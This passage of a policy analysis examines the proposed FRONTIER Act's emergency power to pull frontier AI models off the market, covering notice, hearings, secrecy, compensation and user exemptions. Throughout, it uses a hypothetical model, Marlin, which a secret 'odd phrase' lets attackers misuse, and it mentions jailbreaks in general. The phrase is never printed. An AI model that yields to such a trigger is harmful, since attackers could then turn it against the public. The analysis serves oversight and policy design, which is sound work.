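Public Citizen and other nonprofits have turned to the courts, an approach that needs no new statute or decision by an official. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, Claims Journal reported, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

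Presidents and companies have a harder time influencing a court than a government department, and the companies would be heard before any final judgment. But the judge would have to decide what counts as unacceptably dangerous without a statutory test or a regulator's evaluation. California's main unfair-competition statute also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits may meet this requirement, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do so by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice.

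Even if the plaintiffs win, an order against further development might not remove any model already on sale. The case could also take years, although a judge can grant a temporary injunction much sooner. A lawsuit like this seems more useful for pressuring companies and legislators than for dealing with a fault like Marlin's, which needs a response within days.

### Speed and the right to be heard

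A company may be able to show in an hour that officials have misunderstood a test result. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require the Secretary to give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond, unless the danger is too immediate. The Secretary would have to explain in writing any decision to skip these steps.

This safeguard causes no delay in a true emergency, but it may not protect companies very well. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so an official could try to satisfy the safeguard with a 90-minute ultimatum like the one people on Anthropic's side described in June.

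The hearing afterwards is also slow. The company could wait up to 40 days for a decision, whereas a US food company ordered to stop distribution gets a hearing within two days. Holding a hearing on Marlin within a week would not delay the withdrawal, because the model would already be offline. The main drawback would be more work for the department.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The sponsors presumably wanted to prevent a judge from suspending an emergency order on its first day. But Fable was offline for only about 18 days, so a similar order could end without any court considering whether the evidence supported it. Congress could let a court review the evidence after ten days, with the order staying in force until the court ruled. That would give the company an independent check without slowing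 the first response.

### Secrecy and public reasons

Some evidence may have to stay secret, because publishing Marlin's odd phrase would help attackers and other evidence might come from spies. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Three days after the June order, Hoefer observed that almost everything known about it was second-hand, so outsiders couldn't tell what kind of danger the government thought it was controlling.

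The FRONTIER Act would require an order to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and list the conditions for lifting the order. At a hearing, the company could see everything the Secretary had relied on. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, with secret material in a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary would publish final orders and could remove sensitive details, but would have to explain the removals.

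There is no matching duty to publish provisional orders, so the public might never read one that lasted five weeks. Officials could publish a short notice the next day that names the model and describes the general danger but leaves out the phrase. They could write it in an afternoon, after the order had taken effect.

The hearing right could cause more delay because the bill makes no express exception for classified evidence. Officials might hold off on an order while they looked for other evidence they could show the company. A judge or security-cleared lawyer could examine the classified evidence instead, but the company would then find it harder to respond.

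### Wrongful withdrawals and costly delays

An official who waits for certainty may let an attack happen, while one who acts on every alarming report will sometimes stop a safe model. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *D* the daily damage that an order would prevent if it is, and *C* the daily cost of taking the model offline. The order does more good than harm when

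*p* × *D* > *C*

Officials can justify ordering a withdrawal on weaker evidence when the order does less harm. Suppose attackers using Marlin could do $300 million of damage a day, and taking it offline costs $50 million a day. The order is worthwhile if the danger is more than about 17% likely to be real. If officials exempt hospitals and other safe users, and the cost falls to $20 million a day, the threshold drops to about 7%.

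These numbers are invented, and officials would rarely know the real ones well. But the formula also shows why an early order should be short. At $50 million a day, two days offline cost $100 million, while the full 45 days of a provisional order cost $2.25 billion. Evaluators could probably check the odd phrase within two days, so the first order doesn't need to last much longer without new evidence.

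R Street asked whether every reported vulnerability would give the government a kill switch, whoever reported it. The obvious safeguard is to have government staff reproduce the fault before an order goes out. That might take an hour for Marlin, since they only have to type the phrase. It could take weeks for a model that rarely misbehaves, and officials would then have to decide with weaker evidence or choose a milder restriction.

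The emergency power in Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides no compensation after a mistaken order. Paying the company and its customers would make officials more careful without directly slowing an order, but a department facing a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars might hesitate when it should act. A capped payment for customers who lost an essential service seems a better compromise than full compensation for lost revenue.

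### Users who depend on the model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary exempt particular users and would require every order to include a timeline for compliance. If attackers needed the odd phrase to misuse Marlin, the Secretary could order the public chatbot closed at once and let vetted hospitals keep using Marlin to write discharge letters.

Writing such exemptions takes time if officials have to find out who uses the model. Companies could list their essential customers in advance so that officials know whom to exempt, much as the FAA already knew which airlines flew the 737 MAX. Otherwise, the Secretary could stop all use of the model for a few hours and then add exemptions.

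But only the developer could request the hearing that the bill provides. A hospital that lost access to Marlin would have to persuade the developer to raise its problem, or write to the department itself. Letting essential users apply for an exemption after the order is issued would allow them to make their case without delaying it.

### Political favouritism

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June order arrived, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This shows why companies may distrust a power that a political appointee controls, though it doesn't prove that politics caused the order.

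The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A later administration could avoid that process by citing a different danger, such as the risk of military-intelligence use abroad cited in the June letter. The bill covers orders based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but it would need evidence of officials' actual reasons.

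The bill also has weak safeguards for independence. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, and also appoints the official. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating this position with only a single line in its definitions. The Secretary can also choose the officer who hears the company's case.

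A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. This gives the department a reason not to publish any. Congress could instead require an independent assessment of every order within ten days, including a comparison with similar models. Officials could still act on the first day, but they would have to explain why they had stopped Marlin and left an equally dangerous rival on sale.

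### Would companies stop reporting flaws?

A company that fears a withdrawal order may report fewer flaws in its model. Its competitors may have a reason to over-report flaws in that model if an order would take it off the market.

A high threshold for orders would help, because most jailbreaks wouldn't come near it. The FRONTIER Act's chance to fix the problem would also help, because Marlin's maker would have good reason to report the odd phrase quickly if it could avoid an order by presenting a working filter. Congress could go further and promise lower penalties for early reports, as the US product-safety agency does in effect when it skips a formal finding against companies that recall products quickly. But waiting for a filter would take time, so the chance to fix the fault needs a short time limit when attackers are already exploiting the fault.

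The bill would also reduce the need to trust the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. That is a long time if an attack is under way, though the verifier could report sooner. A developer that failed to meet reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, which is small compared with Marlin's revenue.

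Employees may know about a flaw before any verifier does, but the summary mentions no protection for whistleblowers. Adding it would not slow the government down and might save weeks. Government evaluators under the proposed SAFE AI Act could also find flaws that nobody had reported. But even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028, after an 18-month delay.
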